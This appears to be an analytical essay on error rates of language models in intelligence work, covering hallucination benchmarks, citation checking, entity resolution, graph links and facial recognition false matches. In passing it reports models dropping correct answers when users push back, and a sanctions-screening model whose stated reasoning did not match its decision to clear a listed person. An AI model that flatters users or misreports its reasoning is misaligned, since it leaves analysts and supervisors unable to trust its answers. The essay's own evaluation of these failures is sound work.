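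When evidence is missing, a model may answer from what it learned in training. One encouraging measurement of how often this happens comes from *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), in which models explored databases that included company filings and hospital records, and reported what they found. The testers counted statements that were true but that the model could not have derived from the data. Most models made none in the sample, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro under 1%. The instructions told the models to rely only on the data, which probably helped. The count also left out false statements, which matters because a model that fills a gap in a file on an obscure person will usually be wrong.

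Sometimes the question contains the mistake. "When did Keller sell the warehouse?" assumes that Keller owned a warehouse and sold it, and a model may supply a date even if he did neither. *HalluScore* (2026), an Arabic test built to provoke errors, found that false premises and misleading wording drew wrong answers from every model, while plain factual questions drew the fewest wrong answers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use chatbots without a lawyer, because the model may base its whole answer on their misunderstanding of the law.

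A leading question shows the model which answer the analyst hopes for. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that models' accuracy fell by as much as 27% when users suggested a wrong answer. Some models also abandoned correct answers when asked if they were sure. Those models are now out of date, and current ones may be less prone to this, but an investigator with a theory often asks leading questions, so even a modest tendency to agree would matter.

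Mistakes can also persist through a conversation. In *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5 repeated about 5% of the wrong references from its first answer in later answers, and a version that reasons for longer repeated about 9%. An analyst should start a new conversation before checking an answer with the same system.

Summaries tend to lose words such as "may" and "according to". A summary might turn "According to an informant, Keller may own the boat" into "Keller owns the boat", while the citation still leads to the right report. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) found a similar tendency in summaries of scientific research, where models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to make broad generalisations. The problem may be worse in intelligence reports, because several people often summarise the same claim in turn, and any of them may drop the hedge.

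### Measured rates on supplied documents

Lawyers ran into these problems early. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports that in 2024, general chatbots hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their answers to researchers' questions about American court cases. Companies had meanwhile begun selling tools that retrieved real cases before answering, and some advertised that this avoided hallucinations. That same year, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked three of these tools about 200 questions and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

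Retrieval helped the lawyers but left far more errors than the advertising implied. The models behind those tools are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. Counting an unsupported citation as an error, even when the statement is true, is still right for intelligence work.

Invented answers are easiest to count when the tester knows that no answer exists. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of made-up facts. Some of the questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. A model made an error if it supplied the missing fact.

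Roig tested 35 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model first read about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very roughly 24,000 English words. At its best setting, the best model invented answers to 1.2% of these trap questions. The next best group did so for between 5% and 7%, and the median model for about 25%.

These rates apply only to questions that the documents don't answer. Suppose 30 of an analyst's 100 questions have no answer in the archive. At a 6% rate, a model will invent about two answers, and at 25% it will invent seven or eight, and the analyst won't know which ones.

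Finding facts and declining to invent them were separate abilities. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document but invented answers to more than half of the trap questions. A sales demonstration in which a system finds everything the buyer asks for is therefore poor evidence that it won't invent answers. Roig also found that removing the randomness from a model's choice of words, a common precaution, didn't reliably help. In slightly more than half of the combinations tested, models invented fewer answers with some randomness.

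Most models did worse on longer collections. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers to more than 10% of the trap questions. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% on shorter collections to 14% at 128,000 tokens and about 70% at 200,000, so a good result on short files is weak evidence of how a model will perform when an agency loads a whole case file. Several of the best models at shorter lengths were not in the 200,000-token test, and Roig tested none of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The current closed models may do much better.

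Other tests grade longer answers, and their results look worse because one error can fail a whole answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes FACTS Grounding, a test in which a model writes a long answer from one document. The answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or avoids the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 74% of the time, GPT-5 70% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76%, according to *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026). The remaining 24% is the share of its answers that failed, not the share of its sentences that were false.

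Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles and uses its own detector to check the summaries for errors. In its late-2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had errors in 3.3% of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, had errors in 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both exceeded 10%. Error rates rose with the length and complexity of the article.

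This test's instructions forbid inference, so a sound inference may count as an error. That might partly explain why stronger models did worse, although the results don't separate inferences from inventions. Analysts often want inferences, but they need the model to label them so that a reader knows "they probably met" was inferred from two hotel bills, not reported by a witness.

### Genuine citations that do not support the sentence

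*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. An agency can nearly eliminate the first kind by having a simple program look up every record number in the archive, but the second kind is harder to catch.

The same paper gives figures from a 2025 test called DRBench, in which research agents wrote cited reports. The cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with web search. Even at 94%, if errors were independent, an answer with 20 citations would have about a 71% chance of containing at least one that didn't support its claim. On another test, drawn from real users' requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. That test used a different scoring method,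 so the results aren't directly comparable.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two useful ratios. Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the statement. Each statement may have several supporting sources, and citation thoroughness is the share of all these statement-source pairs that the answer cites. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are sound, so its accuracy is 4/7. There are ten supporting pairs in total, so its thoroughness is 4/10. Neither ratio counts sources that contradict the answer, which an intelligence analyst would want to know about first.

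An analyst can check whether a record supports a model's statement without knowing what produced the statement. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues, correctly, that nobody can reliably trace a statement back to the material that produced it. It also calls retrieval with citations unproven in this setting and argues that answers may change when someone repeats the question. The agency has to save the exact answer and the records cited for it, because a second query may not reproduce them.

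### Checking an answer about a shipment

An analyst can check a cited answer in five steps.

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true or false by itself, and replace words such as "they" with names.
2. Open the record cited for each claim. If the exact wording matters, go back to the recording or the original language.
3. Mark the record as supporting, contradicting or silent about the claim as written, including its dates and hedges.
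4. Search for records that ought to exist if the claim were false.
5. Ask the system again in a new conversation, with the premise reversed.

Suppose an analyst asks, "How did Keller get the weapons parts into Trieste in May?" The system makes five claims, each with a citation.

| Claim | What the cited record contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keller's company shipped 40 crates from Gdansk on 3 May. | A shipping document for 40 crates of pump parts, loaded on 3 May | Supporting |
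| The crates reached Trieste on 11 May. | A port log that gives their arrival as 14 May | Contradicting |
| Melnik paid for the shipment. | A transfer of €6,200 from a Y. Melnik to the shipping company, with no invoice number | Silent |
| The crates contained weapons parts. | An informant's report that, according to a dock worker, they may have contained weapons parts | Silent |
| Customs officers did not inspect the crates. | The customs log for 11 May, which does not mention the crates | Silent |

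All five records exist, and four of them concern the right company or shipment. Only one supports its claim, so the citation accuracy is 1/5. A hurried reader would accept the bank transfer as evidence because it has the right surname, the right company and a believable amount. But it may have paid for something else, and this Y. Melnik may be another man. The informant's report supports a weaker claim, that a dock worker thought the crates might contain weapons parts, which the analyst can keep.

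The customs claim fails because the arrival date is wrong. The log for 11 May could not have mentioned crates that were still at sea. The analyst searches the later logs for the crate numbers and finds an entry for 15 May, which records that officers opened six of the crates and found pump housings. This contradicts the last claim and is weak evidence against the weapons claim. If four of the 40 crates had held weapons parts, officers opening six at random would have missed all four about half the time.

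The original question assumed that there were weapons parts, so the analyst now asks, "Which records show that the crates held only pump parts?" A good answer would cite the shipping document and the inspection, mention the informant, and add that 34 crates stayed closed. If the system instead answers that the crates certainly held only pump parts, both of its answers have repeated the assumption in the question and added nothing to the evidence in the records.

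The analyst can now write that Keller's company shipped 40 crates declared as pump parts, that customs officers opened six and found pump housings, and that an informant passed on a dock worker's suspicion about weapons. The account leaves out Melnik until someone finds an invoice. The check might take an hour. For a report with a hundred claims, the analyst could start with those that would change a decision if they were false.

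### What automated checkers catch and miss

Few analysts have an hour to check every answer, so agencies will want software to do some of the checking. The usual method is to give a second language model the source and the answer and ask it whether the source supports the answer. Cheng and colleagues tested such judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. Their published rates imply that 68 of the answers contained something unsupported and 252 did not.

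| Judge | Unsupported answers caught, of 68 | Sound answers wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an earlier prompt | 10 | 3 |

As a judge, GPT-5 missed about a third of the unsupported answers, and only 40% of the answers it flagged were actually unsupported. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, agreed with the human raters on 81% of answers, more than any other judge in the comparison, but caught only 10 of the 68 unsupported ones. Its agreement was high because most answers were supported and it passed nearly every answer. Anyone buying a checker should therefore ask how many errors it caught and how many false alarms it raised, since a single accuracy figure can hide both.

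These mistakes distort the benchmark too. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judges for FACTS Grounding. If both judge other answers as they judged this sample, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. GPT-5.2 scored 76%, which is so close to this limit that the test may no longer show how many errors the best models still make.

The judges in this comparison date from 2025 and had to assess long answers as a whole. Current models are stronger, and comparing one claim with one short record is easier. I expect a good checker to catch the wrong arrival date nearly every time. Dropped hedges and missing links, such as the absent invoice number, are probably harder to catch. Vectara's own researchers write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that specialised detectors and general models both still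 struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

A checker's instructions can also make it too lenient. One prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, rates a source as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. Under that rule, the port log would probably pass because it confirms that the crates reached Trieste, and the bank transfer and the informant's report would probably pass too. The checker should be instructed to decide whether the record supports every part of the claim and to quote the supporting words, which an analyst can compare with the record in seconds.

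Even a perfect comparison of claim and citation misses several errors. It will not find the customs entry for 15 May, because the answer never cited it. It will accept a sentence that Whisper invented, an informant's lie, and a bank record that belongs to a different Melnik if the record doesn't show the difference. A checker that runs its own searches for contrary records could find the customs entry, but it uses the same archive and may repeat the same bad search.

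Checkers can also help an agency find which step of a system needs repair. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method for research systems in which several agents pass work to one another. The method samples sentences from each agent's output, discards those that need no citation, and checks the rest against what that agent had received. In the shipment example, this would show whether the search agent misread the port log or the writing agent changed 14 May to 11 May. The final answer looks the same in both cases, so the agency needs to keep every intermediate text.

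## Checking whether a link between people is real

The bank transfer from "Y. Melnik" in the shipment example may have come from a different man. Attributing it to the right person depends on entity resolution, as does every claim about who knows whom.

### How software decides that two records concern one person

*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes four stages in matching records that concern the same person. Software first breaks each record into comparable fields, such as name, date of birth and address. It then sorts the records into groups, called blocks, and compares only records in the same block, because comparing every pair in a million records would take about 500 billion comparisons. Next it decides which records in a block concern the same person. Finally it merges those into one representative record.

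Blocking can cause missed records. If the software groups men by the first letter of their first name, it will never compare "Iouri Melnyk" with "Yuri Melnik".

The simplest rule for comparing two records requires every field to agree exactly, so one typing error keeps a person's records apart. Most systems therefore tolerate small differences. A common measure, *edit distance*, counts the characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into another. It works poorly for transliterated names. Four changes separate "Abd al-Rahman" from "Abdurrahman", the Turkish spelling of the same name, but only two separate "Melnik" from "Melnikov", which is a different surname.

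The software then weighs each field using two probabilities: m, the chance that the field agrees when both records concern one person, and u, the chance that it agrees when they concern different people. An agreement multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and a disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). Agreement on sex roughly doubles the odds, while agreement on an exact date of birth might multiply them by 20,000. Programs usually add up match weights, which are the base-2 logarithms of these ratios.

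A match on a rare value deserves more weight than a match on a common one. *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage* (Winkler, 2000) explains this for surnames. Binette and Steorts cite a count of 15,980 papers by a "J. Lee" in one medical index, where over two-thirds of authors shared a name with someone else. In an example from the documentation for Splink, record-linking software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, two records agree on first name, surname and date of birth. Their total weight is 15.69, or odds of about 53,000 to 1 in favour of a match. About 15 of that weight comes from the rarity of the three values. Without it, the odds would be less than 2 to 1.

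Somebody must also set a threshold, the score above which the software treats two records as one person. Raising it reduces false merges but misses more real matches. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) found this trade-off in older string-matching methods but hardly at all in language models, whose scores clustered near 0 and 100. Allen and Hatfield count this as an advantage, but it also means that an agency can't reduce a language model's false merges much by raising the threshold.

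### Two men called Melnik

Suppose an archive contains records of these two men.

| | Man under investigation | Man who phones Keller |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the record | Yuri Melnik | Iouri Melnyk |
| Year of birth | 1984 | Not recorded |
| Address | 8 Harbour Street, Gdansk | 8 Harbour Street, Gdansk |
| Activity | Suspected of smuggling | 14 calls to Keller |
| 9 March | At sea in the South Atlantic, according to a crew list | Signed for a rented van in Gdansk |

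The surname Мельник is spelled the same in Russian and Ukrainian, but it becomes Melnik under Russian transliteration rules and Melnyk under Ukrainian ones. The software is right to treat these as one name, and checking the original script would not tell the men apart.

If the archive covers 200,000 men and 1 in 5,000 has this name, about 40 men share it. Based on the name alone, the chance that both records describe the same man is about 1 in 40. The software then adds the address to its calculation, using an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that two unrelated men give the same address. The expected number of other men with this name at this address is therefore 40/10,000, or 0.004, and the calculated chance of a match is 1/(1 + 0.004), or 99.6%. Because this is above the 99% threshold, the software merges the records.

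But 8 Harbour Street is a seamen's hostel where 2,000 of the 200,000 men have stayed. This raises the expected number of other men there with the same name to 0.4 and lowers the chance of a match to 71%. Many of the guests are Russian or Ukrainian sailors. If 1 guest in 500 has the name, there are about four other candidates and the chance is only 20%. The software wrongly treated the hostel as an average address and assumed that the name was no more common there than elsewhere.

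The system now gives an analyst the answer that Yuri Melnik, a suspected smuggler, has phoned Keller 14 times. Neither man is both the suspected smuggler and the caller. The analyst opens the phone record and finds the right name and address, so the citation appears to support the claim.

The crew list places one Melnik in the South Atlantic on the same day that the name appears on a van rental in Gdansk. Unless somebody else signed for the van, there are two Melniks. An analyst who doubts a merge should look for such conflicts first, because one solid conflict outweighs many agreements. A passport number or a father's name can also show whether two records refer to the same person.

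Real pairs can be just as close. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists and similar registers from many countries, and a matching program it uses scored the pair at 0.98 out of 1. But the men's national identity numbers and fathers' names show that they are different people.

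### A telephone in Takhar

On 2 September 2010, an American air strike hit an election convoy in the Afghan province of Takhar. Villagers, the Afghan government and Western researchers believe it killed ten civilians, according to The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'*. NATO maintained that the strike had killed a Taliban commander.

*The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011) reconstructs the case from interviews with survivors, Afghan officials and officers of the special forces unit responsible. The details here come from passages that appear in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011). A detainee's information led the unit to Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar, and analysts mapped the phones linked to him. They came to believe that Amin had taken over the SIM card of a Kabul number he had been calling, and that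 he now went by the name Zabet Amanullah. But Amanullah was a real person, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was campaigning for a parliamentary candidate.

Several facts could have shown that Amin and Amanullah were different men. Amin later told a researcher that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone two days before the strike. Passport stamps showed that Amanullah was in India for medical treatment at a time when the analysts thought their target was running operations in northern Afghanistan. His part in the election campaign was public. It isn't known whether the analysts had a record of the call, but they did not look into Amanullah's life.

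The unit insisted that its technical evidence was irrefutable and said it had been targeting the telephones, not a name. This defence is weak, because the phone was of interest only if Amin was carrying it. Clark's evidence is much stronger, because a researcher interviewed Amin in Pakistan after the strike.

A shared phone number or address can be misleading even when there is no technical error. Families share a phone, people resell prepaid SIM cards, and phone companies give old numbers to new customers. Hundreds of companies may register at one accountant's office. Before relying on a shared number or address, an analyst should find out how many other people in the archive have used it, and whether the two records date from the same period.

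### What a false merge passes on

If each Melnik has 100 contacts and they share none, the merged record has 200. Every contact of one Melnik is now two steps from every contact of the other, which creates 10,000 false connections. An analyst studying one of those contacts may never see Melnik's name, only a warning that the contact is two steps from a suspected smuggler.

Software can also merge further records automatically. For example, when OpenSanctions' analysts decide that two records describe the same politician, the system also merges the records of the posts that politician held, which is sensible if the analysts were right. About a third of the 755,540 pairs that Smith and colleagues published came from such automatic merges.

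The final stage of entity resolution combines linked records into one representative record, which can destroy the evidence that two people were wrongly merged. The representative record usually has room for one date of birth, so a conflicting date may disappear. Binette and Steorts warn that later analyses become overconfident if they ignore uncertainty about the links. An agency should keep the original records and show the probability of each merge in any answer that depends on it. When an analyst separates two people, the system should record that they are different, or the next round of indexing may join them again. The agency also has to find every report that used the merged file.

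### How well language models match records

Language models match messy records much better than older programs. Smith and colleagues compared several on pairs of sanctions, company and political records. OpenSanctions' program used fixed features, such as the similarity of names and dates. The following error rates are calculated from the comparison's published results.

| Matcher | Different people or things wrongly merged | True matches missed |
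|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' program | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the older program, which OpenSanctions sets to a very low threshold because people review its suggestions. The pairs are also hard, because an earlier search had already found something in common between the records. Even so, going from 62% to 4% would save reviewers much work and keep many innocent people out of the wrong file. Newer models may do better.

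The scores look better than they should because 77% of the test pairs were true matches. GPT-4o reached 99.0% on *F1*, a measure that combines the share of claimed matches that are real with the share of real matches found. The older program reached 91.3%, but a program that called every pair a match would score 87.0%. About 1% of GPT-4o's merges in the test were false. With the same error rates, about 26% would be false if only 10% of the pairs were true matches.

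Models in this test were instructed to treat two records as the same unless they found proof of a difference. That rule suits a bank that must not miss a sanctioned customer. In an intelligence archive, it could merge the records of two men with the same common name when the agency knows little else about either. The typical record in the test had only five completed fields.

Allen and Hatfield found that language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best older method and found 11% more true matches. They tested the models on names and addresses of organisations, leaving out people's names because so many on American sanctions lists are transliterations. Matching transliterated names is the problem an intelligence agency most needs to solve. The larger models took almost half a second per comparison, so an agency would have to use a faster method to choose which pairs to give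 them.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested searches for people's names, using 12,200 invented bank customers and the British and EU sanctions lists. A conventional search found every listed person under an exact name, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. Adding a search by meaning, which also covered names in their original scripts, raised this to 74%. A model that reviews the search results cannot recover the people who were missed, because they are not in those results.

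Three openly available models then reviewed the alerts from the conventional search. For every 1,000 customers screened, they sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people for further investigation, compared with 24.4 for a rule that checked dates of birth. But they cleared between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people they should have sent for investigation. After Huyut removed 21 faulty test cases, the rule cleared none. One model, against its instructions, treated small date errors as proof that the customer and the listed person were different people. Another usually described the match correctly but cleared the person anyway, so a supervisor who read only its reasons would not have noticed the error.

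Huyut recommends having a rule compare the dates and a model judge the names, with people reviewing a sample of the cases the model clears. He did not test this combination. The design seems sensible for an archive too, but a false merge can do as much harm there as a missed match, so people should also review a sample of the matches the model accepts.

A model's errors can change with the writing system. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked small models, in the Indian language Marathi, whether two names, such as a birth name and a pen name, belonged to the same person. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. It almost never matched names belonging to different people. Gemma-2-2b, by contrast, accepted about three-quarters of the false pairs in Devanagari. Much of Qwen's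 problem was a badly placed threshold for accepting a match. Moving it raised the average of its accuracy on true and false pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%. An agency should therefore measure errors and set thresholds separately for each script. Extra training may also help. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) taught a model to identify the parts of Indian names before teaching it to compare them.

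### Turning text into a graph

Archives describe many relationships in sentences, which a model can turn into a *graph*, a network of people, places and events joined by links. The model reads one passage at a time and lists the people and things in it. It then writes each relation as a triple, such as (Melnik, met, Keller). Software merges entries that appear to concern the same person and stores the result. To answer a question about Melnik, the system follows the links from his entry.

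*Less is More* (2025) proves, under simple assumptions, that without entity resolution the graph adds nothing to ordinary retrieval, because nothing joins the entries from different passages. Every connection across documents therefore depends on at least one merge of entries.

The extraction step, called *relation extraction*, makes its own errors. *LinearRAG* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity, which can become a triple saying he did. Similarly, "Keller denied meeting Melnik" could be recorded as a meeting. An analyst who sees only the graph cannot detect this, so each link needs to lead back to the full source sentence.

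Models are especially poor at recognising when a document states no relation between two names. In *DOREMI* (2026), a GPT model looked for relations between every pair of entities in documents from DocRED, a standard test set. Nearly 20% of the relations it reported matched the answer key, and its F1 score of 8% implies that it found only about 5% of the relations in the key. It also used 11 types of relation that were not on the list it had to choose from.

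Some of these apparent errors may be true relations that the answer key lacks. *Kastor* (2025), which studied smaller models on a different task, found that more than half of one model's false positives could be genuine discoveries. But the GPT model did no better on Re-DocRED, a version of DocRED with many missing relations restored. On that version, 16% of its answers were right. A question about one pair and one kind of relation should be easier for a model than a question about every pair at once.

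*Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) sorted models' errors on academic articles. The rarest was confusing one kind of relation with another. LLaMA2 and GLM2 more often missed a relation, while T5 more often reported one that did not exist. An analyst checking a link should therefore first ask whether the text states any relation.

Graphs also tend to use the same line for very different relationships. Suppose a newspaper lists Melnik and Keller among 300 visitors to a trade fair. This shows only that someone mentioned them together, and they may never have spoken. Fourteen calls between their phones show contact, if each man was using his own phone, but not what they discussed. A message agreeing a price for moving some crates, followed by a payment of that amount, would be evidence that they acted together. More evidence of the same type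 would not establish a stronger kind of link, so more calls alone would not show that they committed a crime together. Each link should carry its type and date, and the answer should not claim more than that type supports.

Graphs have had mixed results in question answering. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) reports that graph systems found more of the relevant medical material than plain retrieval did, with one reaching 84.3%, but they also brought in so much irrelevant text that their answers suffered. This was partly because models had extracted relations from each passage separately, which left contradictions in the graph. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) found that a graph helped with questions that needed two steps but increasingly failed on those that needed three or four, partly because the system searched only two steps deep.

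Graphs did much better when the system could establish identity first. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a graph system looked up a unique identifier for each person or thing before it read any text, so text about other people with the same surname never reached the model. It passed at least 14 of 15 attempts at questions about identity across documents, while retrieval by similarity passed 6. An agency can use this method wherever its records contain passport or company numbers, but a nickname in an intercepted call comes with no such identifier.

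### Errors in long chains

A link between two people often depends on several steps. For example, Melnik uses a phone, that phone called a warehouse, the warehouse belongs to a company, the company employs a driver, and the driver works for Keller. If each step is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For ten steps, it is about 60%.

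The weakest step matters most. If four of the five steps are 99% reliable and the identification of Melnik's phone is 50% reliable, the whole chain is correct about 48% of the time. Rechecking the other four would barely change that figure.

Errors in a chain of links are often not independent. If all five steps depend on the same merged record, they may be right or wrong together, and the chain could be as reliable as that one merge. The 95% must also be the share of similar links in this archive that are real. An agency cannot take it from a matcher's test score, because the base rate of real links may differ between the archive and the test data.

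Searching for a path makes false links more likely to appear in the answer. A false merge joins two unrelated groups of people, creating a shortcut across the graph. An agent that tries thousands of routes between Melnik and Keller will find such shortcuts more often than their share of all links would suggest.

### When a path between two people means something

Even a chain of true links may prove very little. If everyone has 100 contacts, three steps from one person can reach up to 100 × 100 × 100, or a million people. The real number is lower because people share contacts, but it is still large. Stanford News (2016) reported that the US government had limited its phone searches to two steps, down from three, to catch fewer people. According to SADO, a public defenders' office in Michigan, a study that year estimated that a two-step search from a single number, using 18 months of records,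 still covered about 25,000 people.

In *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023) used a month of records from 1.4 million phone users to simulate surveillance of a random 0.01% of them, about 140 people. Following their contacts for two steps exposed 18.6% of all communications on the network, and three steps exposed 86.6%.

Some paths between people in phone records run through numbers that many people use. *MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) analysed the records of hundreds of volunteers, only two of whom had called each other. On average, a volunteer was still connected to more than 10% of the others in two steps and more than 65% within four. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone connected 17.5% of the volunteers. Calls from the same telephone salesmen connected others.

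An agency can't judge whether a path between two people is informative without knowing how often unconnected people in the same archive have one. A program can draw 1,000 random pairs and count how many have a path. The pairs should resemble Melnik and Keller in their number of contacts, their town and their trade, because two men in the Gdansk shipping business will share acquaintances whether or not they are smugglers.

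Suppose 400 of the 1,000 pairs have a path of three steps or fewer. If every pair of real accomplices has one too, finding such a path between Melnik and Keller multiplies the odds that they are accomplices by 1/0.4, or 2.5, which is the most it can. Odds of 1 to 1,000 before the search would rise to at most 1 to 400.

The agency could then remove voicemail, call centres and other very busy numbers, and count a link only between people who have called each other at least twice in a month. If 10 of the 1,000 random pairs still have a path, and half of all real accomplices do, the ratio is 0.5/0.01, or 50. Finding a path would raise the same odds to 1 to 20. That might justify reading more of the records the agency already lawfully holds, but Melnik and Keller would still probably not be accomplices. The 1-in-100 figure applies only if the analyst chooses these filters before looking at the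 two men.

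## What facial recognition searches showed about false matches

Facial recognition decides whether two photographs show the same person, much as entity resolution decides whether two names refer to the same person. Its false matches have a long public record. Testers have measured these errors on millions of photos of people whose identities they knew, and lawyers and journalists have traced several from the search to an arrest.

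### From one comparison to 12 million

Suppose a camera photographs Keller with an unknown man. If the analyst suspects that the man is Yuri Melnik, software can compare the photo with the one in Melnik's passport, which is called *one-to-one verification*. If the analyst has no idea who the man is, software can run a *one-to-many search*, comparing the photo with every face in a *gallery*, a stored collection of photos of known people.

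Both methods turn each face into a list of numbers and give each pair of faces a similarity score. As with name matching, the system's owner sets the threshold for a match, and a higher threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones. The *false match rate* is the share of pairs of different people that score above the threshold.

Patrick Grother, who tests facial recognition software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example in *Face Recognition* (2026) of a casino that compares its visitors with 500 known cheats. If the false match rate is one in a million, each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of matching somebody on the list. With 10,000 visitors a day, the casino gets about five false alerts daily. If the software also spots one real cheat that day, five of the six alerts are false.

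For a gallery of N people and a false match rate of f, the chance that an innocent person matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, the same formula as for misleading searches. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 12 million photos would match 12 strangers on average. For only one search in 1,000 of that gallery to produce a false match, the rate would have to be about 1 in 12 billion. Grother notes that some algorithms don't follow this formula and keep the chance of a false match roughly constant as the gallery grows, so an agency should measure that chance on a gallery as large as its own.

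A larger gallery also contains closer lookalikes, for the same reason that the tallest of 12 million people is taller than the tallest of 500. The best match from a national database may therefore look convincing and still be the wrong person.

Police trying to identify a suspect often set no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps the eight with the highest scores. If the suspect isn't in the gallery, all eight are false matches. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that case at 100%, so avoiding a misidentification depends entirely on the person who reviews the list.

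### What laboratory tests measure

The best current algorithms rarely miss someone who is in the gallery. According to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, the company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% in a 2025 NIST test with 12 million police photos. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a competitor, announced in August that it had taken first place on a gallery of that size and had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since 2025.

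Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photos. In 2023, algorithms could find it from a photo with his head turned 60 degrees, and by 2026 they could find it from a full profile.

The 0.07% figure is the failure rate when searching for people who are in the gallery. A police force can't use it to work out how often a search for someone outside the gallery will point to an innocent person.

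False matches also vary much more between groups than misses do, as NIST reported in 2019. For one 2023 algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother gives these approximate false match rates for pairs of people from the same group:

- 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35
- 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under
- 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65

Better cameras won't remove the difference in false match rates between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches occur even with excellent photos, because some people look alike and an algorithm may give strangers from one group higher similarity scores than strangers from another. One possible cause is that the training photos include too few faces from the first group. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. Missed matches depend more on the photo.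 For example, poor lighting can hide a dark-skinned person's features.

*New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports NIST's finding that searches of an FBI gallery produced more false positives for African American women. But some algorithms did not show this pattern, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

The number of false matches also depends on who is in the gallery. In another of Grother's examples, a gallery holds 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from a second group, whose rate is 1 in 10 million. If police search for 1,000 innocent people from each group, they get about 200 false matches in the first group and eight in the second, so the first group has 96% of the false matches although it makes up a fifth of the gallery.

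A bad photo can make the software miss people, and Grother shows that it can also create false matches. A face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a stranger, and one algorithm's false matches increased as heads turned away from the camera. Some camera footage is about that poor, so an agency should reject such images before the search.

### Live cameras on British streets

Laboratory testers know who is in every photo, but on a street nobody knows how many people on the police *watchlist* (the gallery of people officers are looking for) walk past. Street results also depend on whether people look down or walk through shadow, which threshold and watchlist the police choose, and what officers do after an alert.

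Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, give the most detailed account of false matches in facial recognition searches. The two University of Essex academics observed six of the force's trials between June 2018 and February 2019 and could analyse 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 alerts as not credible. They tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26 but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

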